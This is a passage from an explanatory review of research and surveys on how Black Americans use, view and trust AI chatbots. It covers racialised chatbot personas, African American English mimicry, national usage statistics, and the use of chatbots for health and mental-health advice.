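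Ministral's large gap comes mostly from unusually calm white personas, since all three models gave Black personas similar average scores. GPT-5-nano's result for men may not apply to women. The regression estimates imply that it scored Black women about 6 points higher than white women, although a joint test of whether racial gaps differed by gender fell just short of significance. The audit also tested only how the models fill in questionnaires, and a companion might behave differently in a conversation about someone's day.

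In the interviews, participants gave a GPT-5-nano companion a name, race and gender, then talked to two versions of it without knowing how they differed. The researchers had instructed one version to act out its race and mention it naturally. They had told the other that it had no specified race and should not claim or imply one, even if asked.

Four of the 12 interviewees were Black and a fifth was Black and white. All five were men, so the study includes no Black women. One interviewee preferred the version that mentioned its race, and the "vast majority" preferred the one without a race. Claire and colleagues do not break down this preference by the interviewees' race.

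The version that mentioned its race sometimes did so awkwardly, with lines such as "Growing up as an Asian woman", which some found forced or disorienting. One Black man, P4, thought it felt accurate but found the other version more grounded and saw nothing stereotypical in it. He did have his own expectations of a Black companion, though, and complained that one answer undermined the way Black people "always want to defend themselves".

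Some participants thought the version without a race was better at playing the race they had chosen. The chosen race stayed on the screen beside the conversation, so participants could read an ordinary answer as coming from a Black person even when the chatbot didn't mention being Black. The interviews therefore show that most participants disliked a companion that talked about its race, but not whether people want a companion with a race at all.

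The conversations were also unusual because participants opened with questions adapted from the questionnaires, such as whether the companion would use violence to protect its rights. The researchers had switched to this method because race mattered so little in pilot sessions with ordinary scenarios, such as meeting at a party. Most interviewees had never given a companion a race before the study. P4 had used Replika, a companion app with visual avatars, and assumed that his was "just a random avatar".

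Still, many participants gave the test companion their own race, and several valued familiarity. P5, another Black man, chose a Black companion partly because he had had few detailed interactions with people of other races. He expected its answers to differ little from any other companion's, except perhaps on "certain sports" or "certain foods". Food also helped make Liv look like a caricature, so even a modest expectation like his can be hard to meet.

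### Assistants that draw on Black sources

An assistant can draw on Black history, writers and organisations without pretending to be Black. ChatBlackGPT, launched on Juneteenth in 2024, is an attempt by Black technologists to build an assistant with this focus. Aisha, from the nonprofit Onyx Impact, is also intended for Black users.

*Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (Egede, Al Haque et al., 2025) compared ChatBlackGPT with ChatGPT on 271 questions related to Black people and the African diaspora, taken from a collection based on Reddit and TikTok posts. Both assistants gave similar advice in a neutral or positive tone. ChatBlackGPT's answers were harder to read, mostly at college level, while ChatGPT's were closer to high school level.

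The researchers also read the answers to four questions closely. One question came from a Black woman planning a trip to learn about the civil rights movement. ChatGPT advised her to read local authors, while ChatBlackGPT recommended John Lewis's *Walking with the Wind* and Isabel Wilkerson's *The Warmth of Other Suns*. ChatBlackGPT also gave more historical background and discussed safety in more detail. It suggested Black-owned businesses to everyone, whereas ChatGPT did so only for users who said they were Black. ChatGPT tended to write about "locals" when the question was about Black communities.

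The named books are more useful than advice to read something. But four questions are too few to establish a general difference, and the researchers did not check the accuracy of the safety advice, which a Black traveller might rely on to avoid a town with a history of excluding Black people. They also did not test asking ChatGPT directly for Black authors and Black-owned businesses. If that works just as well, the advantage of a separate assistant is that users do not have to specify what they want each time.

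No users took part in the comparison. Egede and colleagues wrote that no research had examined when and how Black communities might use such assistants, and they planned a survey, interviews and workshops to find out. So far, the evidence that users want this kind of tailoring comes mostly from other projects. In the breast cancer study, for example, one woman objected to statistics on Black women's higher death rates that came without reasons, because they implied "some flaw in being a Black woman". She wanted the chatbot to explain the environmental, economic and systemic causes, which a Black name or picture would not have done.

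### Whether the findings conflict

The studies tested different features in different settings, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | How the assistant signalled race | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basoah and colleagues | Phrases in AAE | Questions about videos | About 70% of AAE speakers preferred standard English |
| Liao and He | Visual persona | Conversation about mental health | People favoured chatbots of their own race, Black participants most of all |
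| *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* | Partner presented as Black or white | Cooperative game | All groups favoured partners presented as white |
| Langevin and colleagues | Picture of a Black woman named Ebony | Invitation to breast screening | Small, uncertain gain over a version with no persona |
| Claire and colleagues | Companion that mentioned its race | Questions about aggression and submissiveness | Most of the 12 interviewees preferred a version that did not |

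Someone can want an assistant to have a Black face and use standard English. The IBM employees asked for something close to this, and many of the women in the screening study liked the picture of a Black doctor who wrote in standard English. The purpose of a conversation may also matter, since a person talking about depression may want to feel close to the listener, while someone identifying a watch mostly wants the right colour. The preference for standard English in the video experiment is therefore compatible with Liao and He's results.

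Two disagreements are harder to explain. Iacobelli and Cassell used language to signal ethnicity, as the video experiment did, yet their Black participants preferred an ethnic match. The cooperative game assigned a race to the AI itself, as Liao and He's study did, yet its players favoured white partners. The quality of the imitation could explain the first disagreement and the task could explain the second, but nobody has tested either explanation by varying that factor alone.

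People's objections are more alike than their preferences. They seem to accept a picture or a shared accent more readily than an assistant that draws attention to its race, through a name like Ebony or a story about growing up. A study could test this directly by using the same Black avatar in every condition and varying only how often the chatbot refers to its background.

### The case for and against mimicry

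The case for replying in AAE starts from fairness. An assistant that always answers in standard English treats that variety as neutral, so AAE speakers have to adapt and standard English speakers do not. Claire and colleagues draw on earlier work that describes two ideas of fairness, in which a system either behaves identically towards every group or adapts to each one. Identical treatment avoids stereotypes but keeps whatever default the developers chose.

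Some users also enjoy hearing their own variety of English. In the video experiment, 30% preferred the AAE version even though its phrases were clumsy. If 30% of all AAE speakers felt this way, a policy of never using AAE would disappoint many people.

Supporters can add that the majority's preference may come from prejudice. Someone who learned at school that AAE is bad English may trust a machine less when it uses AAE. One participant thought the AAE version didn't "know how to speak proper English", and Basoah and colleagues argue that technology has led people to expect standard English by default. These influences probably explain some of the preference. But people also have ordinary reasons to want a clear, formal answer from a factual tool, and a developer would need better evidence than this that the choice isn't really theirs before overriding it for their own good.

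The main argument against mimicry is that speaking a community's dialect can amount to claiming to belong to it. Software doesn't belong to any community, so its use of AAE is a false claim. Basoah and colleagues take this view, but they also recommend using feedback from users to make the AAE more authentic. That would help if people object only to bad AAE, but if they object to any AAE from a machine, a better imitation would still be a false claim, and perhaps a more convincing one.

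In a parallel experiment, the same researchers gave 487 LGBTQ people who used queer slang a chatbot with phrases such as "Yasss queen!" Queer slang also marks membership of a community, yet participants split almost evenly between the two versions and felt more social connection with the slang version. Basoah and colleagues suggest that AAE is more personal because people often learn it at home as children, whereas most people pick up queer slang later. This is plausible, but then membership alone cannot explain the objection to AAE. Researchers could learn more by showing AAE speakers identical replies and telling half the speakers that Black writers wrote them.

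Successful mimicry could also cause problems. One of Claire and colleagues' interviewees, P12, worried that companies would give a chatbot a race to gain users' trust. In Liao and He's study, racial matching affected how comfortable people were disclosing personal information. That effect could help someone talk about depression, but it could also help a company collect information or sell a product. P7, the interviewee who was Black and white, feared that an AI might work out a user's race from their data and tailor its answers to it.

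An assistant that switches to AAE without being asked must also predict which users want it to. A user's race and dialect aren't enough to tell, since someone can use AAE with friends and still not want it from software.

With a setting, the assistant would not have to guess which variety of English a user wants. It could understand AAE by default, answer in standard English, and switch to AAE only when the user asks. One of Claire and colleagues' interviewees proposed something similar, with the companion first asking people about their preferences. This would serve both the 70% and the 30% in the video experiment. It would not improve the AAE itself, though, and a user who enjoys a caricature could still share it with people who never chose it.

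## Trust and everyday use

People often use tools they do not trust. Suppose a Black paralegal asks a chatbot every morning for court cases that support an argument. It has given her invented cases before, so she looks up each new case in a legal database and cites only those she finds there.

In this section, use means turning to a tool at all, even sceptically. Reliance means acting on the tool's answers, and trust means believing that they are worth acting on. The paralegal barely relies on the chatbot, because she acts on what she finds in the database. Someone with an eviction hearing tomorrow and no lawyer might follow a chatbot's advice while doubting it, which is reliance without trust. Trust was also only weakly linked to reliance in the video experiment by Basoah and colleagues.

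Trust depends on the task. A paralegal may trust a chatbot to correct her grammar but doubt the cases it cites and refuse to give her clients' names to the company that runs it. A user who suspects racial bias may think a chatbot is accurate for other people but not for them.

### Chatbot use among Black adults

The latest national figures come from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of Black adults use chatbots, compared with 46% of white adults and 70% of Asian adults. The table shows the percentage of each group who use chatbots at all, daily and for particular purposes.

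| | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian (English speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 49 | 46 | 49 | 70 |
| Use them daily | 24 | 20 | 26 | 47 |
| Search for information | 42 | 39 | 41 | 66 |
| Tasks at work (employed adults) | 36 | 36 | 37 | 60 |
| Fun or entertainment | 28 | 22 | 27 | 35 |
| Create or edit images or videos | 23 | 22 | 24 | 38 |
| Medical advice | 21 | 18 | 23 | 39 |
| Diet and fitness information | 21 | 16 | 25 | 31 |
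| News | 18 | 10 | 17 | 29 |
| Emotional support or advice | 15 | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| Companionship | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The sample included 505 Black adults. The full report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), gives a margin of error of 4.9 points for them and 1.9 for white adults. The margin for a difference between the two groups is √(4.9² + 1.9²), or about 5.3 points, so Black adults' three-point lead in overall use could be due to chance. The true figure for Black adults could plausibly be anywhere from two points below the white figure to eight points above it, so Black adults are unlikely to be far behind.

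The gaps in news and emotional support are eight points each, which is probably too large to be due to chance. About 31% of Black chatbot users have used one for emotional support, compared with about 15% of white users.

Black adults are also about as likely as white adults to have a smart speaker (35% and 33%), even though most complaints about accents concern voice assistants. But owning a speaker is weaker evidence than using a chatbot, since people may keep a speaker they no longer talk to.

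### Attitudes to AI in general

Black adults are less likely than white adults to expect harm from AI, but no more likely to expect benefits. In the February survey, 35% of Black adults and 43% of white adults thought that AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 15% of each group expected a positive effect. Among Black adults, 26% expected a negative effect on themselves and 20% a positive one, compared with 33% and 21% of white adults. Black adults were more often unsure how AI would affect them (27%, compared with 18%).

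In the 2024 survey behind Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 47% of Black adults and 54% of white adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In June 2026, Pew found that 52% of all adults felt this way.

Using AI while distrusting it is common among Americans in general. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots and about 70% expect AI to make their personal information less secure. These figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of adults must be in both groups. About six in ten have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Black adults who use a chatbot they distrust are therefore not unusual, although their reasons for distrust may differ.

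### Black teenagers and schoolwork

Black teenagers use chatbots more than white teenagers do, particularly for schoolwork, according to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Pew surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. The comparison covers all teenagers in each group, including those who do not use chatbots.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
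| Have used chatbots for help with schoolwork | 60 | 62 | 49 |
| Do all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots' help | 18 | 16 | 6 |
| Found chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork | 38 | 32 | 22 |
| Feel extremely or very confident using chatbots | 37 | 26 | 23 |
| Have used chatbots to get news | 29 | 20 | 15 |
| Have used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 21 | 13 | 8 |

Higher use alone does not explain Black teenagers' higher opinion of chatbots. Among teenagers who have used chatbots for schoolwork, about 63% of Black teenagers found them extremely or very helpful, compared with about 45% of white teenagers.

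Income explains some of the heavy use but probably not all of it, even allowing for the imprecision of samples this size. In households with incomes under $30,000, 20% of teenagers do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 15% in households between $30,000 and $75,000 and 7% above that. For income alone to produce the 18% rate among Black teenagers, about 60% of them would have to live in the poorest households and none in the richest. The rate among white teenagers, 6%, is also slightly below that of the highest income group.

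One possibility is that Black teenagers have less access to other help, such as tutors or parents who are free in the evening. Their schools might also encourage chatbot use more, or their friends might use chatbots more. The survey does not show which of these explanations is right.

Caldwell (2026) describes the heavier use as dependence in *New study reveals how dependent Black and Hispanic teens are on AI*, but a student who uses a chatbot for most assignments may still be able to do them alone. The figures also do not show how much these teenagers trust chatbots. Confidence in using a chatbot is mainly confidence in one's own skill, and knowing that chatbots make mistakes may increase a student's confidence.

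### Whether AI designers consider Black people

In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults how well the people who design AI take the experiences and views of different groups into account. Of the Black respondents, 16% said designers considered Black adults' views very or somewhat well, 46% said not too well or not at all well, and 37% were not sure. White respondents were less critical but less certain, with 17% saying well, 37% saying not well, and 45% not sure.

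Black respondents saw a larger gap than white respondents did in how well designers considered Black and white adults. Among Black respondents, 16% thought designers considered Black adults well and 47% thought they considered white adults well, a gap of 31 points. Among white respondents, the gap was 19 points. In addition, 44% of Black respondents said designers did not consider Hispanic adults well.

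Many AI experts share this view. In a separate survey of 1,013 people who had presented or published at AI conferences, 52% said that designers did not consider Black adults well, and 27% said that they did. Only 2% of these experts were Black, so the result mostly reflects the views of experts who are not Black. Only 12% of those contacted took part, and they may differ from those who did not.

Someone can believe that a chatbot's designers ignored Black people without perceiving bias in the chatbot itself. The results are therefore better evidence of how many Black adults expect neglect than of how many have experienced it.

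### A survey of Black women

*Beyond the blank slate* (Guillemet and Korpan, 2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes a survey of 58 Black women that examined where distrust of AI comes from. Marlborough School and a robotics lab at Hunter College in New York ran the survey. They recruited women aged 18 and over through community and personal networks in February and March 2025, and entered participants in a raffle for a $20 gift card.

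The questionnaire combined and modified two existing scales. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale covers hopes and fears about AI. The Historical Intergenerational Trauma Transmission Questionnaire covers the effects of past traumas on later generations. People answer both on a five-point scale.

The women surveyed were enthusiastic about AI but suspicious of the people behind it. Of those who answered, 94% were impressed by what AI can do and 81% thought it had many beneficial uses, but 53% were anxious about its future use. Only 6% thought that organisations used AI ethically, 45% thought that its creators did not care about their community's well-being, and 15% supported its use by law enforcement. Yet 73% wanted to use AI in their jobs. If the same women answered both questions, at least 67% wanted to use AI at work but did not think that organisations used it ethically.

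Women who reported harm from institutions, especially law enforcement and organisations that collect data, were much more likely to distrust AI. Guillemet and Korpan conclude that institutional mistrust is "the primary driver of skepticism". They connect this mistrust to surveillance, biased algorithms and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government doctors left Black men untreated for decades.

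This explanation is plausible, particularly for AI in policing, but the survey cannot establish it because a correlation does not show which factor caused the other, or whether a third caused both. For example, a woman who had read a lot about surveillance might notice more harm from institutions and also distrust AI more. To call mistrust the primary cause, researchers would also need to compare it with other likely causes, such as experience with AI or worries about jobs.

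The commentary also cites a strong correlation between believing that AI will make "people like me" suffer and believing that it will increase unnecessary surveillance. This is weaker evidence because both are negative opinions about AI, and neither describes the respondent's own experience.

In a survey of 58 people, Guillemet and Korpan found no significant correlation between age and negative views of AI. They suggest that the technology industry's focus on younger people may be misplaced, but a survey this small could easily have missed a weak correlation.

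The survey has other serious limits. Women from the same networks may have similar opinions, and without a comparison group, we cannot tell whether other Americans would have answered differently. Neither 73% nor 42% (the share supporting military use) matches a whole number of people out of 58, so some questions probably had fewer answers. Guillemet and Korpan describe the study as preliminary and had not published it when the commentary appeared. It illustrates how enthusiasm and distrust can coexist, but its percentages are not estimates for Black women in general.

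### The claim that perceived bias drives Black users away

It seems natural to expect Black people to avoid tools that they think are biased. The argument has three premises:

1. Many Black Americans perceive bias in conversational AI.
2. People who perceive bias trust the tools less.
3. People who trust the tools less use them less.

If all three are true, Black Americans use the tools less than they would if they perceived no bias.

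The first premise is probably true, but nobody has good national figures for it. The surveys with the best samples asked only about AI in general, while those that asked people about bias they had experienced themselves used small or unrepresentative samples.

| Survey | Questions related to bias | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | None about racial bias among the reasons for not using chatbots | Own use and AI in general |
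| Pew Research Center, teenagers | No results on racial bias | Own use and AI in general |
| Pew Research Center, adults in 2024 | Whether designers consider Black people; concern about biased decisions | AI in general |
| Guillemet and Korpan | Whether AI will harm "people like me"; harm from institutions | AI in general and experience of institutions |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Why voice technology made errors | Personal experience |
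| Liang and Wassink | Whether voice technology ignores their background | Personal experience |

The second premise is plausible almost by definition, at least for the tasks where someone expects bias, but there is little direct evidence for it. Guillemet and Korpan linked distrust to harm from institutions, not to bias the women had encountered in a chatbot. Wenzel and colleagues found that errors lowered Black participants' ratings of a voice assistant, but did not ask whether participants thought the errors were due to race.

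The third premise is the weakest. Adults under 30 are the most likely both to use chatbots (66%) and to expect AI to harm society (48%). Most of the women in the Brookings survey wanted to use AI at work, although very few thought organisations used it ethically. Distrust may still reduce use for some people, who might use a chatbot daily rather than weekly if they trusted it. But usefulness, habit or an employer's instructions can evidently outweigh distrust.

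Gottfried and colleagues asked people who do not use chatbots about five possible reasons for not using them: lack of interest, privacy, accuracy, not knowing how and fear of judgement. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, and fewer than one in five said the same of fear of judgement. Racial bias was not on the list, so the answers cannot show how often it keeps people away. A Black non-user who expects a chatbot to get Black history wrong might have chosen accuracy, and one who expects it to be useless for people like them might have chosen lack of interest.

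Black and white adults use chatbots at similar rates, which is good evidence that perceived bias has not driven away a large share of Black users. It does not rule out a smaller effect. If 54% of Black adults would use chatbots in the absence of perceived bias, the survey's figure of 49% would mean that perceived bias keeps away five in every hundred. To detect such an effect, researchers need to know how many Black adults would otherwise use chatbots, and white adults' rate is only a rough guide.

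### Age, income, access and alternatives

The white rate of chatbot use is a poor guide partly because use varies with age and income. It falls from 66% among adults under 30 to 23% among those 65 and over, so moving 10% of a population from the oldest group to the youngest would raise its overall rate by about four percentage points. Use is 41% among people with lower incomes and 66% among those with upper incomes, so moving 10% from the upper-income group to the lower would reduce the rate by about 2.5 points.

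Black adults are on average younger than white adults but have lower incomes, and these differences have opposite effects on chatbot use. The effects could cancel each other out or hide a moderate effect of bias. Gottfried and colleagues checked whether some racial differences remained after accounting for gender, age, income and education. White adults' lower use of chatbots for news did remain, so age alone does not explain why Black adults use them more for this. The published results do not include a similar comparison of overall use between Black and white adults.

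Some people do not use chatbots simply because they do not know about them. In the February survey, 17% of Black adults had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 13% of white adults. About 51% of Black adults do not use chatbots, so roughly a third of these non-users had never heard of them and cannot be avoiding them because of bias. Among adults who had heard of chatbots, about 59% of Black adults and 53% of white adults used them.

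Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a basic chatbot for free, which may help explain why people use chatbots despite their doubts. A lawyer, tutor or therapist may be better but too expensive, fully booked or too far away. Someone who can't get that help might rely heavily on a chatbot they think is biased, and would look the same in a survey as an enthusiastic user. Pew's figures on emotional support would fit this explanation, but also a preference for talking to a chatbot because other people are less likely to hear about it.

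Among employed people, 36% of Black adults and the same share of white adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but some may have little choice because their managers expect it.

### Avoiding particular tasks

Perceived bias may change what people use a chatbot for more often than whether they use one. One of Basoah and colleagues' interviewees used ChatGPT to plan some lessons but refused to use it for Black history. She would count as a user in a national survey, and Pew's list of purposes would not show what she avoided.

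Liang and Wassink's Atlanta respondents all still used voice technology regularly, but nearly half said they stop using it when it does not understand them. They may not have blamed the errors on bias.

Pew Research Center's 2024 survey may already allow a better test. Pew asked adults whether they had used a chatbot and how well AI designers consider Black people's views. Researchers could check whether Black adults who answered "not well" were less likely to have used a chatbot than other Black adults of the same age, income and education. The result would need careful interpretation, because using chatbots can also teach people about bias. Heavy users might therefore be the most critical, even if bias had driven others away.

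## Asking chatbots about health and mental health

Suppose a Black woman tells her doctor about severe back pain, and the doctor advises rest and a mild painkiller. She then describes the pain to a chatbot. She may suspect that the chatbot learned from textbooks and records that play down Black patients' pain, but she already suspects her doctor of playing it down too. To choose between them, she has to judge which is likely to treat her worse.

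People who dislike a writing tool can write without it, but a sick person's alternative may be a clinic that has treated them badly, or no care at all if they cannot afford a clinic. Black users who expect bias can therefore turn to chatbots to avoid it in clinics, or avoid chatbots because they expect it there too. This makes perceived bias hard to study in health, because someone who asks a chatbot medical questions every week may trust it, or may only distrust it less than the clinic.

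Black Americans have some reason to be suspicious of clinics. Research cited by Parker and colleagues found that Black patients are more likely than other patients to be misdiagnosed by doctors and to have their pain managed badly.

### Hopes for medical AI among 18 Black adults

Parker and colleagues give the fullest account of how Black adults compare AI with doctors. Their study covered both AI that doctors use, such as software for reading scans, and chatbots that patients use. The 18 participants lived in one city in the Southeast and answered a survey in the summer of 2024, before the study's workshops. All but one had used AI, and four worked in health care.

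| | Participants | National sample, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Racial bias is a major problem in health care | 83% | 35% |
| More use of AI would reduce this bias | 78% | 44% |
| AI would lead to better health for patients | 61% | 38% |
| AI in health care is more likely to move too fast than too slowly | 61% | 75% |
| Would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening | 83% | 65% |

Participants saw more racial bias in health care than the public did and were more hopeful that AI would reduce it. These views are consistent, since someone with a lower opinion of doctors can more easily believe that AI would do better.

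However, the comparison with the public is weak. The researchers chose people interested in racial equity in health, so a high figure in the first row is no surprise. The national survey was also about a year and a half older, and many people first tried a chatbot in that time.

Comparing answers across questions is more informative, because the same 18 people answered all of them. Participants most wanted AI that examines a picture to help screen them for skin cancer, which 15 favored. Ten wanted AI to help decide their pain medication for surgery. They least wanted a mental health chatbot, which seven wanted to use and eight did not.

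### Why some expected fairer treatment from a machine

Many participants had stories about doctors. One man, P14, arrived at the hospital by ambulance, unable to move his leg, and the staff asked whether he was faking. Scans showed a ruptured disc in his back, but he waited about four hours for pain medicine. P8 thought doctors unconsciously assume a Black woman is a drug addict and so give painkillers more readily to a white woman.

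Some participants thought AI would be fairer. P13 called it "race-less", and P1 argued that AI would not naturally discriminate against him because it is not a person. He thought he had better chances with AI than with a white doctor.

P1's argument has a gap, because software can discriminate without having any opinion of Black people. Parker and colleagues cite an algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care, which used past spending on a patient as a sign of need. Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them, and the algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients it should have found. P1 could still be right that AI would treat him better than a white doctor would, but that depends on how biased each is, which the workshops could not measure.

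P12 argued more cautiously that Black patients might want AI as "at least having something to check the doc", even though using it carries its own risks. A second opinion can help even if it is no more accurate than the first, as long as it is wrong in different cases. Suppose a doctor misses a condition in 20 of every 100 Black patients who have it, and a chatbot also misses 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it in only about four patients. But if the chatbot reproduces the doctor's false beliefs, both could miss the same 20, and those patients would be wrongly reassured.

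One participant, P5, wanted AI to follow up after an appointment and check that the patient had received what they needed. Parker and colleagues describe such uses of AI as "armor" against bias in health care. They contrast this purpose with the usual aims of medical AI, such as accuracy and lower costs.

Participants also hoped chatbots could improve access to care. P5 said that Black people had fewer treatment centres for mental health and addiction than others did. P6 thought a chatbot could help someone when their therapist was unavailable between sessions. P13 thought a chatbot could be a "soft introduction" to seeing someone in person for people put off by the stigma around mental illness.

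### Why others resisted

One participant (P6) feared that the people who write the software share the belief that Black people's pain is a myth. Another (P11) worried that AI would repeat the bias she already faced in person, and said, "We don't need the machine to feel the same way about us."

P5 had a different objection, which would hold even if the software were perfectly fair. After watching a video about AI that detects pain from a patient's face, she pointed out that medical staff would still decide whether to give the medicine. Similarly, a chatbot can tell a woman that her symptoms call for a scan, but medical staff would still decide whether to order it.

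People who distrust the health system could also distrust a chatbot. P10 said that most people her age would not trust an app with their mental health, because they would think "maybe my therapist is reading this" or fear being locked up. Someone with these fears might avoid the chatbot even if they expected good advice from it.

Several doubts were not about race. P13 said that a chatbot reading text misses the tone of someone's voice. P1, who takes medication and sees a therapist, said that even the people around him do not help much in a crisis, so something on his phone would not be enough. P11 thought that ChatGPT tells people what they want to hear. P5 used chatbots for writing but said of emotional support, "Absolutely not!" A survey that counted all these people as sceptics would overstate how much of their scepticism comes from perceived bias.

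Participants who were hopeful about chatbots were often doubtful too. P6 said that a chatbot could start a conversation people were not having with anyone else, then said a couple of minutes later that it could become a crutch. Parker and colleagues consider such mixed views reasonable, not a sign that participants misunderstood AI. They concede, however, that people who knew more about the companies behind AI might be less hopeful.

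### Whether distrust of doctors leads to trust in AI

P13 thought that Black people were more willing to trust "a faceless, nameless" system than white doctors and nurses because of the country's history. If he is right, people who distrust doctors most should be the most open to AI. But Parker and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Rich in which Black participants who mistrusted doctors and nurses thought AI in health care was just as untrustworthy and unfair.

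Who controls the AI may explain the difference. A hospital that uses AI to decide on painkillers also decides when to follow its advice, so a patient who distrusts the hospital has little reason to trust the result. A patient who asks a chatbot at home, however, can use the answer to challenge the hospital. Researchers could test this explanation by describing the same software to all participants, telling half that their hospital runs it and half that they would use it themselves.

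Giving the software a Black persona does not seem to solve the problem. Parker and colleagues also summarise a study by Harrington and Egede in which older Black adults found Black health chatbots more relatable, but the persona did little to overcome a long history of distrust in health care.

### A chatbot that speaks for the patient

When Kim and colleagues asked people to design their own chatbots during the COVID-19 pandemic, participants expected a chatbot to be a "trustworthy voice" that could represent Black Americans to the medical system. P12 wanted AI to check the doctor, whereas this chatbot would speak to the doctor on the patient's behalf. This would work only if patients trusted the chatbot and doctors listened to it.

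Sixteen of the 18 participants were women, and their average age was 47. Kim and colleagues held the sessions between November 2020 and March 2021, and expected that most participants had never used a chatbot. The designs therefore show what participants wanted from the medical system more than what they thought of existing software. They also recruited participants through a university's health clinic, so they probably missed people who distrust clinics enough to stay away.

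Black adults in *Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults* also wanted help outside the usual channels. They felt they had few chances to talk about their mental health, partly because of concerns about racial bias. They were open to an automated text-message program that they could use on their own. They wanted it to help users find support elsewhere, and they wanted Black people to write its content. Some women similarly wanted the mammogram chatbot Sesi to show a better understanding of Black women's lives.

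A text-message program may suit this wish better than a general chatbot. If people write the messages in advance, Black reviewers can read every one before it is sent, which isn't possible with a chatbot that composes a new answer each time.

### Young people who ask for mental health advice

For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, of whom 94 were Black. They asked whether respondents had ever sought advice from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

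Similar shares of Black respondents (16 of 94, or 17%) and white respondents (113 of 641, or 18%) had done so. But among those who had, Black respondents were more likely to do it at least once a month (adjusted odds ratio 5.45, 95% confidence interval 1.44 to 20.66).

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose 30% of the white users ask for advice every month. Their odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. An odds ratio of 5.45 means the odds for similar Black users are 5.45 times as high, or about 2.34, which is a 70% chance. "Adjusted" means the researchers compared people who matched on sex, age group, type of area and whether they had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health.

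In this example, Black users are a little over twice as likely to ask every month. They could not be five times as likely, because five times 30% is 150%. Word In Black's *The Algorithm May Not See You* (2026) reported that Black youth were around five times more likely than white youth to seek such advice monthly. The article confused odds with chances, as McBain and colleagues do when discussing their results. It also left out that the comparison covers only young people who had already asked a chatbot for this kind of advice.

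The confidence interval is wide. If 30% of white users ask monthly, the lower end (1.44) implies that 38% of Black users do, and the upper end (20.66) implies 90%. The data therefore fit a small difference almost as well as an enormous one, mainly because the result depends on just 16 Black users. Each person's answer accounts for about six percentage points before weighting.

Even the lower end of the range is above 1, which would normally be good evidence of some difference. But McBain and colleagues made 32 comparisons among the users, covering how often they asked, whether the advice helped and whether they told anyone. Only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.01). If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be more than a quarter.

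McBain and colleagues suggest that Black youth may have less access to professionals or find them less responsive to their needs. But the survey did not ask about reasons, and they say further study is needed because the sample was small.

Results on whether the advice helped are even less stable. In the team's 2024 survey, Black users were less likely than white users to find the advice helpful. In 2025, all 16 Black users gave the same answer, so the researchers could not calculate an odds ratio for them. Those users almost certainly said the advice was at least somewhat helpful, as 92% of all users did. Chatbots may have improved in a year, but such a reversal can also happen by chance in groups this small.

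It is also unclear whether Black young people are more likely than white ones to turn to chatbots for emotional support. In Pew Research Center's survey of teenagers, conducted a month or two earlier, 21% of Black respondents had done so, compared with 8% of white respondents. The survey discussed above found almost no difference (17% and 18%). The two surveys differ mainly in their figures for white respondents. They covered different ages and used different wording, which might have affected one group's answers more than the other's.

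McBain and colleagues found that 63% of young users had told nobody about the advice they got from chatbots, with no clear difference by race. This privacy may attract people who fear stigma, but it also keeps parents and doctors from correcting bad advice.

### Adults' use of chatbots for health

Surveys of adults have larger samples and clearer results. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. In the past year, 21% of Black adults had used AI for information or advice about their mental health, compared with 19% of Hispanic adults and 12% of white adults. KFF found no racial difference in the use of AI for physical health.

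*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), by Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, reports on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that asked 3,488 adults, 349 of them Black, about eight reasons for using chatbots for health, such as understanding lab results. A chart from the survey, *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely*, shows that 35% of Black adults and 29% of white adults used chatbots for at least one of these reasons. This six-point gap could be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 6.3 points.

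The clearest racial gap is therefore in mental health. Neither age nor insurance alone can explain much of it, although younger and uninsured people are more likely to use AI for this purpose and KFF points out that age, race and insurance are related. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults and 14% of insured adults had used AI for mental health, a difference of 16 points. For insurance alone to produce the nine-point gap between Black and white adults, the uninsured share would have to be about 56 points higher among Black adults, far more than the real difference. By age, 28% of under-30s and 8% of over-50s had used AI this way. For age alone to produce the gap, 45% of a population would have to move from the older group to the younger one.

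Even people with insurance may not find a therapist who has open appointments, or one they expect to understand them. Among everyone who used AI for health, 65% told KFF that wanting a quick answer was a major reason, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

KFF did not publish these reasons by race. In a separate analysis of people who seek health advice on social media, KFF found that 23% of Black adults and 12% of white adults cited not having a regular provider as a major reason. Black chatbot users may well have similar problems, but people can use social media and chatbots for different reasons. Neither KFF nor Pew reports fear of unfair treatment by a doctor as a reason, so these surveys cannot show how many Black users turn to chatbots to avoid biased care.

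### Whether people think chatbots help

Kikuchi and colleagues also asked whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) gives the percentages for each answer by race.

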